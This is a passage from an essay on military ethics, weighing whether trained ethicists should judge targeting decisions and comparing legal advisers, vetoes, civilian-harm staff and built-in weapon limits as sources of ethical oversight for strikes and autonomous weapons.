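French, an ethics professor, also supports the weak claim in *War and Technology*. She rejects Arkin's view that soldiers under stress are bound to behave badly. She argues that war crimes are the exception in disciplined units, and that armies can use research into their causes to train troops and leaders better. But she doubts that training can make up for a badly designed tool. In one example she discusses, software rates three approaching men as 59 per cent likely to be hostile. The two writers who invented the example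 want soldiers to learn more statistics so that they don't treat 59 per cent as a certainty. French replies that when software labels the men hostile, it does part of the judging that would be left to the soldier if it reported only where they are and what they are doing.

Neither Coffey nor French makes the strong claim. Its most famous precursor is Plato's proposal that philosophers should rule because they know what is good. In a 1972 article on moral experts, Peter Singer came closer to the claim than most modern philosophers have. He argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. He was not writing about air strikes, but if he is right, it is natural to ask why the better judge should not make targeting decisions.

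### What an ethicist could know

Suppose a rocket launcher has stopped beside a farmhouse and will fire at a town in 90 seconds. An armed drone is overhead. The staff expect the rockets to kill five people in the town and an attack on the launcher to kill three in the farmhouse. The officer in charge, who has fought in two wars, wants to attack. An ethicist in the operations room, who has studied the morality of war for fifteen years, tells him not to. The attack is probably lawful, so they cannot settle the disagreement by appealing to the law.

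"Moral expertise" means a claimed ability, gained by training or practice, to judge moral questions better than most people. For the ethicist, it could mean several abilities that do not always go together. She is probably better at argument. If the officer says the family must have chosen to stay, she will notice that he has no evidence they were free to leave. She may also remember that he refused a similar attack last week, when the three people at risk lived in a friendly village, and ask him how the two cases differ.

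A person trained in ethics almost certainly knows more moral theory than someone without that training. She can explain why many philosophers think it is worse to kill three people than to fail to save five, and why others think the choice should depend on how many people die. But she can know both positions thoroughly and still pick the wrong one.

Practical wisdom is Aristotle's name for the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act on it. He thought young people could excel at geometry but not at this, because it takes experience. French gives an example from Somalia in 1992. Michael Campbell, a colonel in the US Marines, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor settlement. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His superiors on the radio and the men around him urged him to fire, but he hesitated, perhaps because of the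 way the turrets moved. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing inside.

Campbell also needed the strength to do what he thought was right while everyone was shouting at him to do the opposite. That strength is a separate ability, since a person can see what is right and still give in. Nothing in the story suggests that he needed moral theory. But people retell the story because he turned out to be right. If there had been soldiers in those tanks, some of his marines might have died because he hesitated.

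### Deferring to a moral expert

Even if the ethicist is the better judge, it is not obvious that the officer should do what she says without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that morality requires people to choose the right action and to understand the reasons for it. Suppose the officer holds fire only because the ethicist told him to, and thirty seconds later the family runs out of the farmhouse and across a field. Unless he knows her reason, he cannot tell whether it still applies. He would also be able to explain little about his decision to the people in the town afterwards.

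David Enoch, another philosopher, defended moral deference in 2014. By his argument, an officer who knows that someone else judges such cases more reliably, but insists on using his own judgement, takes an avoidable risk with other people's lives. The family in the farmhouse would hardly accept his moral development as a reason for taking it. This is a good reply, and it would support the strong claim if the officer really knew that the ethicist was more reliable.

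Moral judgement in targeting is hard to check because no later event will show whether saving five people justified three deaths. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting the days when it rained, and staff can check a damage estimate against the rubble. The difficulty also arises in a Canadian experiment reported in *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, in which Thompson, Granek and Vartanian (2026) asked people to imagine commanding a camp that civilians fleeing shellfire wanted to enter. Civilian participants split about evenly, while around 80 per cent of military participants refused entry. Military experience may have taught them something about the dangers of admitting the refugees, or it may have taught them to care less about refugees, and the votes are consistent with both explanations.

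Moral judgement can be tested indirectly. A good judge should not change her verdict because someone described the same options in a different order, a test that several language models failed. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. An army could also ask candidates about past atrocities that nearly everyone now condemns. This would help it reject terrible judges, which is useful for the weak claim, but it would not identify the best ones. A doctorate in ethics shows that someone knows theory and can argue, but the strong claim requires evidence that people with this training reach better verdicts.

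### Whether studying ethics changes what people do

Since nobody can score moral verdicts directly, researchers have mostly studied conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared American ethics professors with other philosophers on 17 measures. These ranged from fairly serious matters, such as giving to charity and donating blood, to minor ones, such as slamming doors at conferences and ignoring students' emails. Overall, they counted bad behaviour in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of 9,568 observations of the other philosophers. The ethicists' true rate is probably between 1.5 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than that of the other philosophers.

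Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it was bad to eat meat from mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the 33 per cent of other philosophers who said so. A study in German-speaking countries by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner produced a similar result, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*.

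These studies are weak evidence about whether ethicists would judge a strike well. They measured behaviour, and people who behave badly can still have good judgment, just as a doctor who smokes can still diagnose lung disease. Most of the comparisons were with other philosophers, who are also trained in argument. The behaviour was also unlike anything that happens in a war. Schwitzgebel and Rust say they did not test whether ethicists are better at resisting authority or false ideology, which is the kind of conduct Campbell needed. The results do undermine a simple argument for the strong claim, that ethicists can be trusted with lethal decisions because they are better people.

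Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, thought such findings challenged the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over behaviour. A later experiment suggests that teaching, at least, can have some effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 philosophy students into two groups. One read an article about the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then looked at what food the students bought.

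Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) reported in an earlier summary that the share of purchases that included meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards in the group that studied meat ethics, and stayed at 52 per cent in the group that studied charity. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The same researchers found a similar effect in a follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023).

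This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of professors, because the researchers controlled who studied what and did not rely on students' accounts of their own behaviour. It suggests that an army should teach the decisions its officers will face, rather than rely on a general course in moral philosophy. But the experiment does not show whether the class improved students' judgement or only persuaded them. The class discussed one question, and most philosophers who write about that question lean the same way. An army could use the same method to persuade officers to accept more civilian deaths.

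The study closest to war took place in Iraq. American soldiers there had some ethics training, but *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on moral injury, notes that more than 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines still faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle. It attributes this to teaching that concentrated on theory and rules. After the 2006 army survey that Arkin cites and a 2007 survey with similar results, the American general commanding a division in Iraq ordered a new programme.

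*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes training in which senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start a discussion. A team that included a psychiatrist, lawyers and a chaplain wrote the script. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered an anonymous survey about four months before the training began with 421 who answered one at least three months after it.

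| What soldiers reported | Before | After | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 29.7% | 20.7% | Unlikely |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Very unlikely |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Very unlikely |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | Possibly |
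| Said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | Quite possibly |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | Very unlikely |
| Met an ethical situation they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% | Very unlikely |

This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between the two surveys. More time at war is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the second group had seen more combat, and soldiers who saw more combat behaved worse. It is also unlikely that the worst offenders refused to answer. Of the 500 soldiers the researchers approached after the training, 79 declined, and about 47 of them would have to have damaged property to bring the rate of property damage back up to 13.6 per cent. More worryingly, the training may have taught soldiers what their leaders wanted to hear, so that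 some behaved as before but stopped admitting it.

Even if we accept the results, they concern how soldiers treat people they meet, not how commanders choose targets. Only 36 of the 421 soldiers in the second survey were officers or warrant officers. The measure closest to targeting was whether units ignored the rules of engagement. It showed no clear improvement, though so few soldiers had reported this beforehand that the survey could easily have missed an improvement. More than a third of the soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

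Another reason the Iraq study supports the weak claim better than the strong one is that the soldiers' own leaders taught the programme. Warner and colleagues think it worked because those leaders discussed ethics openly and made their expectations clear, and that the choice of film clips mattered much less. If so, soldiers may have learned more about what their commanders would tolerate than about how to reason through hard cases. That knowledge is useful, but only if the commanders' expectations are decent.

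Training for harder cases would probably need to include more ambiguous situations. In *Battlefield ethics training*, Thompson and Jetly (2014) discuss programmes that aim to help people notice a moral problem, judge it and gain confidence in handling it, and they recommend building ethical scenarios into field exercises. Thompson and colleagues have since run experiments in such an exercise for unarmed United Nations observers, in which trainees came across a militia abusing civilians. When the militia's leader was angry, trainees tried harder to calm him and said they felt more empathy, but raters who coded their behaviour also judged it condescending, insulting or threatening more often. What people say about their conduct under stress can therefore differ a good deal from what others see, which is a reason for caution about surveys like the one in Iraq.

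Thompson and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the effect of scenario training on ethical decisions remains under-researched, with the Iraq study a notable exception. The experiments in which soldiers and cadets received AI advice do not fill this gap, because they did not compare people who had studied ethics with people who had not. American cadets reversed their moral choices when an assistant changed its recommendation, which is evidence that AI can sway moral judgement but not that an ethics course would prevent it. French cites a medical study in which senior doctors were much more likely than junior ones to trust their own judgement over a machine's. Experienced officers might also be harder to sway, but that would help only when the machine is wrong.

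### The launcher with 90 seconds left

Whether the officer should listen to the ethicist depends on what they disagree about. Suppose the ethicist thinks a launcher's crew are packing up to leave. The officer has watched many such crews and recognises that they are lowering the stabilisers, which they do just before firing. They disagree about a fact, and the officer is much more likely to be right. An army that left targeting to people trained in ethics would be giving this decision to the person who understood less of what was happening.

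In another version, she reminds him of the attack he refused last week near the friendly village. He can check this against his memory in a few seconds. If the only difference he finds between the two cases is whose civilians are at risk, he has a good reason to hold fire, and he doesn't have to trust her expertise. But he has to recognise this quickly, which should be easier for an officer who has practised such cases in training. This version therefore supports the weak claim, though no study has shown how much the practice would help.

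The case is hardest when they agree on every fact but she thinks killing three people is worse than failing to save five. In the formula C ≤ k × A, C is 3 and A is the five lives in the town, so the attack passes only if k is at least 0.6. She puts k lower than that and he puts it higher. The strong claim should be most convincing here, because the question is purely moral. But her years of studying it show that she knows the arguments, not that her value of k is more accurate than his. Singer's case for moral experts also relied on their having plenty of time, and she has 90 seconds.

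Her disagreement should still make the officer less sure, and if he only slightly favoured attacking, it might change his mind. But he cannot treat holding fire as neutral, because the rockets will then probably kill people in the town. One of them has to decide, and without good evidence that she is the better judge, it should be the officer, who knows the battlefield and has to answer for the attack.

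Using an autonomous weapon would remove the deadline, because the commander would decide before launch how much danger to people in farmhouses is acceptable, possibly with days to consider it. The ethicist can explain why she would set a lower limit, he can question her, and they can test her reasoning on other cases. She is far more useful here than in the final 90 seconds, and the commander can understand her reasons instead of deferring to them. The case for consulting ethicists is therefore stronger for autonomous weapons than for ordinary ones, but autonomy adds little reason to put them in charge.

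### Objections to relying on ethicists

If an army left the launcher decision to ethicists, the outcome might depend on who was on duty, since a utilitarian might attack and a Kantian might hold fire. A defender of ethicists can fairly reply that officers disagree too, and that the rival theories agree about a great deal, including that nobody should bomb a refugee camp to frighten people. An ethics course can teach officers that common ground and show them where it ends, so the objection is only a minor problem for the weak claim. It is much more serious for the strong claim, because the theories tend to agree in easy cases, where an army hardly needs an ethicist, and to disagree in cases like the launcher, where it might want one.

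A soldier might object instead that ethicists do not know enough about war. They may lack factual knowledge, such as what stabilisers mean, but they can learn some of it, and commanders themselves depend on analysts and lawyers for much of what they know. Ethicists may also lack the relevant moral knowledge. Robinson, in *Ethics Training and Development in the Military*, asks whether the ethics a soldier's role requires is the same as the ethics of ordinary life. If it is different, a civilian ethicist may have the wrong expertise. The military participants who refused to admit the refugees tended to defend their choice by citing the whole deployment and its long-term aims, which civilians might easily overlook.

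The reply is that the role itself needs a moral justification, and people inside it may be badly placed to see when it has gone wrong. An officer who has learned to think about the whole deployment may stop noticing the family at the gate. Someone with experience of both soldiering and ethics might do better than someone with experience of only one. Robinson, for example, served as an officer in the British and Canadian armies before he wrote about military ethics. This reply supports teaching ethics to officers and teaching ethicists about war, but it does not show that ethicists should make the targeting decisions.

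The remaining worry is that an army will use ethicists to make its decisions look respectable. Something similar has happened with psychologists. In 2015 an independent review found that American Psychological Association officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose enough not to restrict psychologists who took part in interrogations. An ethicist in the operations room could play a similar part, especially if the army pays her and can replace her. Because ethicists disagree, a commander who wants approval can probably find one who sincerely agrees with him.

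Defenders can answer that the same danger applies to lawyers, and few people conclude that armies should do without legal advice. An outsider could also check how often the ethicist objected and what happened when she did. If she has reviewed 200 attacks and opposed none, or opposed 20 and changed nothing, her presence is no evidence that anyone judged the attacks well. Training many officers offers some protection, since an army can pick one agreeable ethicist more easily than a whole officer corps. But officers can also learn the vocabulary of ethics to justify what they already meant to do, and it would be hard to distinguish them by written examination from officers who had changed their minds.

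## Who supplies ethical reasoning inside the armed forces

Even if the officer rather than the ethicist should decide about the rocket launcher, an army still has to settle who advises him and whether anyone can overrule him. The argument's sixth step is that only someone with command authority can both make the ethical judgement binding and answer for it. That is hard to dispute when the officer has 90 seconds to decide. With an autonomous weapon, other people have more chance to take part, because much of the judgement is made before launch.

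Suppose a colonel has released drones against ammunition trains in a rural district, and the campaign is going slowly. Her general tells her to extend the district to a town where trains often stop beside a school. The order is probably lawful, since the drones break off when they detect a crowd, but the colonel doubts that it is right. She has a day to decide. An army could arrange the decision in four ways:

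- The colonel has had ethics training and decides alone.
- An adviser counsels her, and she decides.
- A second officer reviews her order and can veto it.
- The people who designed and approved the drone have already set limits, such as no attacks within 500 metres of a school, and the software enforces them.

Each arrangement should be assessed by whether its judgements are binding, who is accountable for them, whether they can be made at the speed of the attack, and whether they can withstand pressure from superiors.

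If the colonel decides alone, her decision is binding and she is accountable for it. She can also set the drones' limits before launch, so speed is a problem only when something happens that she did not foresee. But she is vulnerable to pressure from the general, who writes her appraisal and can replace her. Ethics training might help her see what is wrong with the order, but there is little evidence that it affects targeting, and it does not protect her job. The problem gets worse when more junior officers decide. A captain may know more than a general about what is happening on the ground, but he has less standing to refuse an order. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the authorisation level for lethal force, according to current and former national security personnel.

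### Legal advisers

Armies have decades of experience with lawyers as advisers to commanders. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on the Geneva Conventions and the protocol, and on how to teach them to the troops. The article does not require commanders to ask for advice or follow it. The United States has not joined the protocol but still gives its commanders lawyers, and a federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independence of the lawyers' advice.

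In a targeting cell, the lawyer reads the file and asks how the analysts know that a building is what they say it is. She checks the plan against the rules of engagement and the estimate of civilian harm, and may suggest a smaller bomb or a different time. Planners often change a proposal to meet her concerns, so she seldom has to say no. Her influence is hard to measure because a lack of formal objections doesn't show whether she improved hundreds of strikes or none.

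The law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed American military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2010 she concluded that they could make troops more likely to obey the law. She found them most effective when they worked closely with the soldiers they advised but also belonged to a separate legal hierarchy. Her evidence came mostly from the lawyers, who had reason to think well of their own work. The geographer Craig Jones, who also interviewed military lawyers, argued in a 2020 book that they help armies carry out attacks as well as restrain them. Both can be right, because making a strike less harmful also makes it easier to approve.

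Even when commanders accept a legal adviser's advice, later units may not receive it. In March 2003 Nicholas Mercer, the chief legal adviser to the British division that invaded Iraq, saw soldiers holding prisoners hooded and in stress positions. He objected, and the division ordered its troops to stop hooding. That September a hotel receptionist named Baha Mousa died in British custody after soldiers from a later rotation had hooded him for most of 36 hours and beaten him. The public inquiry into his death found that the ban had not reached everyone who needed it. The order could protect later prisoners only if commanders kept repeating and enforcing it. This case concerned prisoners, but an adviser's limits on a drone could also be lost when a new unit takes over.

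The firing of senior American military lawyers raises the question of whether legal advisers can resist pressure. *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General Joe Berger, the army's top uniformed lawyer, questioned the use of Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement and the mass dismissal of Pentagon staff. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, fired him and his air force counterpart, Charles Plummer. Hegseth called them potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also lowered the rank of the services' top legal posts from three stars to two.

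Although Berger's known disputes were not about targeting, two military lawyers told Bertrand that fear of dismissal had made them more nervous about giving independent opinions. Another thought the change was overdue because lawyers had begun to act like a "shadow command". He has a point, because lawyers have no authority to choose a war's aims. But if they keep their doubts to themselves, the commander loses the benefit of their advice while still appearing to have taken it.

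American strikes on boats that the government says carry drugs show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. Several current and former military lawyers told Bertrand that the strikes did not appear lawful. A Pentagon spokesman replied that no lawyer involved had questioned the strikes, and the Pentagon's lawyers were deferring to a Justice Department opinion. If that opinion is wrong, a lawyer advising the commander can do little about it.

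More lawyers have since left or moved to other work. Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026) reports that from September 2025 the Pentagon authorised about 600 military lawyers to serve as immigration judges. A Senate committee has asked Congress's audit agency to report by April 2027 on the effects, including on military readiness. Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* reports that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the country's most senior officer, was leaving nearly a year early. Widmar gave family reasons, and nothing in Rutledge's report contradicts him.

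### A second officer with a veto

Israel comes closest to giving its lawyers a veto. Its chief military lawyer does not take orders from commanders on legal questions, and the army treats his office's legal opinions as binding. A commander may not attack a target that a legal adviser finds unlawful, but still decides whether to attack one that the adviser finds lawful.

A military lawyer can keep the power to veto strikes but have little influence over them. The Israeli officers who described Lavender also said that early in the Gaza war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army says it assesses proportionality separately for every strike. If the officers are right, whoever accepted that number had already made most of the decision, and a lawyer reviewing a single strike could only check that it was within the limit.

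A country in a military coalition often appoints a "red card holder", an officer who can keep its aircraft out of an attack that breaks its laws or policy. The Netherlands had such a system in 2015, when its aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the strike set off munitions stored nearby, killing at least 70 civilians, and that the Dutch public did not learn of their country's role until 2019. A Dutch commission of inquiry later found that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence. A red card is of little use to an officer who sees the same incomplete file as everyone else, because he can refuse only for reasons he knows about.

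In a hypothetical example, planners propose 100 attacks, of which 20 would be wrong. The colonel approves 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of the other 80. A second officer has the same error rates, and an attack goes ahead only if both approve.

| | Colonel alone | Colonel and an independent second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 3 |
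| Justified attacks refused | 80 × 0.05 = 4 | 80 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 8 |

The veto prevents about five wrong attacks and blocks about four justified ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm holding fire would cause, which is greater for a launcher about to shell a town than for an ammunition train that will pass again tomorrow. The veto also helps only if the officers make different mistakes. If both rely on a database that lists a school as a naval building, as the American one did at Minab, the second signature won't catch the error.

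Another advantage of a legal veto is that the lawyer must cite a rule, which other lawyers can check. An ethics officer who thinks a target is too close to a school has no comparable text. She is replacing the commander's view of acceptable risk with her own, and there is no good evidence that training in ethics makes hers more accurate. Her veto could still be justified without relying on expertise, as a requirement that two people agree before a strike that would kill near a school. That requirement is reasonable for orders given a day ahead, but it would be a bad rule at the launcher, where the second officer might not answer in time.

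Sharing the decision also affects who answers for it. If the ethics officer stops an attack and the train delivers shells that kill soldiers at the front, she should have to explain why she stopped it. If she allows the attack, both officers are answerable, but each may have checked less carefully because the other was checking too.

### Chaplains and civilian-harm staff

Soldiers confide in chaplains, and many armies expect chaplains to advise commanders on morale and ethics. A chaplain's position also depends partly on a church outside the army, which may make chaplains harder to intimidate. But they command nobody, so a commander can ignore their advice.

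The law is a reason to keep chaplains out of the targeting cell. Additional Protocol I protects chaplains from attack as religious personnel if they do exclusively religious work, and helping to choose targets would be hard to count as religious work. American policy is also moving away from a broader role for chaplains. Sampson (2025) reports in *Hegseth orders overhaul of Chaplain Corps* that Hegseth wants to restore the corps's focus on religious ministry. In September 2026 he also announced an Office of Religious Affairs, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*.

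Civilian-harm staff are much closer to targeting. The Pentagon set up its programme in 2022, after years of heavy civilian losses in Iraq and Afghanistan, and placed specialists in its regional commands. They worked out where civilians lived and what they were likely to be doing. In some cases they acted as a "red team" and argued against a proposed strike, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. They had no veto. Their main contribution was factual, but a commander has to know that a school is there before she can weigh the danger to it.

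In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, reduce the programme to a small office in Washington or close it. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, warned that losing the staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth cut the programme anyway, from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but ProPublica reports that it had one when the Iran war began.

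Even working eight hours a day for twenty days, one person would have had less than ten minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. A full team's job included noticing places like the school in Minab, though it might still have missed the school.

The Pentagon has replaced some of this work with software. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defence official's claim that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection". Investigators of the Minab strike reportedly heard that staff had trusted Maven to flag old intelligence. Maven may well search more images than sixteen people could, but the official's claim needs evidence, and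 the Pentagon has not published any.

The cuts may also have put the department in breach of the law. In May 2026 its inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). According to Just Security, the department had not fully implemented any of the programme's objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already complied with the law. Yet in April he had proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. The Pentagon said in May that final decisions were pending. The United States sent no delegation in September when its allies met in Brussels to discuss civilian protection, in a group it had founded with the Netherlands.

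The commanders' response is the most encouraging part of this record for the sixth step. They defended the people who sometimes told them not to attack, partly because good information about civilians made their strikes more accurate. Hegseth overruled them, so their authority did not protect the advice either.

### Limits set before anyone goes to war

The remaining arrangement builds ethical judgement into the weapon or the conditions for using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers carry out these reviews and assess whether a weapon can be lawful, but not whether a lawful use would be right.

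France's defence ministry has had an ethics committee of civilians and officers since 2020. In 2021 the committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy under human command. Britain's defence ministry also has an ethics panel for AI. Both bodies advise on policy and do not review individual attacks, so their advice binds officers only if ministers turn it into rules.

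A software limit works fast and does not get tired. The 500-metre rule would keep the colonel's drones away from the school even if the general were shouting at her, but it would also keep them away when the school was empty for the summer and the train was carrying shells for an attack that night. Designers cannot foresee every such case. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that complex systems can also behave in ways nobody programmed, and recommends oversight throughout a system's life as well as limits in its design. Somebody in the armed forces therefore has to keep checking how the system behaves.

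The October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggests that the Pentagon has too few people to supply ethical reasoning. Four of ten officials reported requirements out of line with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The GAO's review director told NPR, in a report republished by KJZZ, that the memo containing the tenets does not have the status of a department instruction. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is a good sign if someone acts on the findings.

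The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. The coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said more collaboration might have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. The office does not approve weapons, and most of the surveyed projects had at least begun to follow the responsible-AI tenets. These audit findings are better evidence of a shortage of expertise than of unethical design.

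Reviewers of some weapons now face pressure to hurry. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Ten days may be plenty for a device that shoots down drones over an empty field. Requiring officials to justify refusals is also sensible in itself, but it makes approving a request easier than rejecting it unless approvals need an equally careful explanation.

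### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots throughout the American armed forces. A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing it and aims to have it working by 1 October 2027. Whoever runs the command could influence the limits on many future weapons, so it matters whether anyone there has the job of questioning those limits.

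The published accounts of the Autonomous Warfare Command's documents name nobody responsible for ethical reasoning, and none mentions a legal or ethical review. National Law Review lists the tasks in the founding memo, which include planning the command, recommending investments, coordinating staffing with the services and designing a faster way to buy equipment. A second memo, dated 30 November, sets deadlines for guidance on robotics careers, talks with Congress and nominating a commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission, which includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

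The command's weapons are still subject to senior approval under the Pentagon's directive and to the ordinary legal checks. These apply to the whole department, so a plan for a new headquarters need not repeat them. Some of the missing posts may also be added once the command has a staff.

The plan for testing weapons is more worrying. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants to test systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat". The project's leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Armies learn things in combat that they can't learn on a test range. But if "performance" means targets destroyed per dollar, a drone that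 endangers civilians near schools could score higher than a safer one. To prevent that, someone has to count the civilians each system kills, and the Pentagon has dismissed most of the people who did that work.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Does the judgement bind? | Who answers for it? | Does it work at the speed of the attack? | Can it resist pressure from above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
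| Commander with ethics training | Yes | The commander | Yes, for cases she foresaw or can still stop | Only as far as she will risk her post |
| Adviser | No | The commander, and the adviser for careless advice | Mostly before launch | Poorly, if superiors can dismiss the adviser |
| Second officer with a veto | Yes, but only to stop an attack | Both officers | Mostly before launch | Better, if someone else controls the officer's career |
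| Limits in the design | Yes, until someone changes them | Those who set, approve or change them | Yes | Against a local commander, but not against those who control the software |

The table supports a weaker version of the sixth step. Only a commander can order the attack and adjust it as the battle changes, so she must make the final judgement to kill. But a second officer or a designer can bind her by refusing, and both can answer for what they did, so the word "only" in the sixth step is wrong about decisions *not* to attack.

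The best arrangement for the colonel probably combines several of these. She would decide whether to add the town after hearing from a lawyer and from someone who knows when children use the school. The adviser could put an objection on record and send it to an officer outside the general's command, who could suspend the order for a day. The drone would have a few fixed limits for cases that almost never have exceptions. This would slow the campaign a little and give the colonel some support against the general. Protecting her from a defence minister who can replace everyone involved would require a safeguard outside the chain of command, such as a law that lets the minister dismiss a senior adviser only for stated reasons.

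### Refusing an order

Soldiers are supposed to be the last safeguard. Under international law, obedience is no defence for carrying out a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality should be obvious to anyone receiving it. Soldiers have no duty to refuse orders that are merely doubtful, such as the general's order about the town, because an army could hardly function if they debated every one.

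A case from Israel in 1956 shows how human judgment can limit the harm from an unlawful order. Border police were ordered to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in several Arab villages. Many villagers were working in the fields and had not heard about the curfew. In Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly fifty people as they came home. Officers in neighbouring villages had received the same orders but did not carry out such killings. The court that later convicted some of the Kafr Qasim policemen held that the order was manifestly unlawful, which it compared to a black flag flying over the order.

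If drones running the same software had enforced the curfew, every village might have fared like Kafr Qasim. Soldiers differ, which makes an army less reliable at carrying out atrocities. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of five people, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If the order needs only one person, the chance of refusal falls to 20 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so five may offer much less protection than this. At My Lai in 1968, many American soldiers obeyed orders to kill Vietnamese villagers, but Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom nobody had ordered to shoot, saw what was happening, landed between the troops and some of the villagers, and reported the massacre.

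With an autonomous weapon, the duty to refuse moves to the people who set it up and launch it. If a general wants drones to kill every man in a district, someone has to change the target category from "armed person" to "man" and someone has to launch the drones. The launcher cannot plead that the drone chose the victims. But a technician who sees only a new settings file may not realise what he is helping to do, so he needs the order in plain words to be able to refuse it.

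Sometimes an order to launch an autonomous weapon becomes wrong only after the launch. If soldiers surrender an hour later, the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders does not protect them, because nobody gave such an order and no one is present who could decline to shoot.

Arkin's ethical governor, built into a weapon, would block an unlawful attack even when frightened soldiers might obey the order, and nobody can change the laws of war programmed into it without permission from two people. That rule helps against a rogue colonel but much less against a government that appoints both people, since one update could remove the same restriction from every drone overnight. A government that wanted thousands of soldiers to commit the same crime would have to persuade or frighten them, and some would probably refuse or tell someone.

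## Whether AI companies may set ethical limits on targeting

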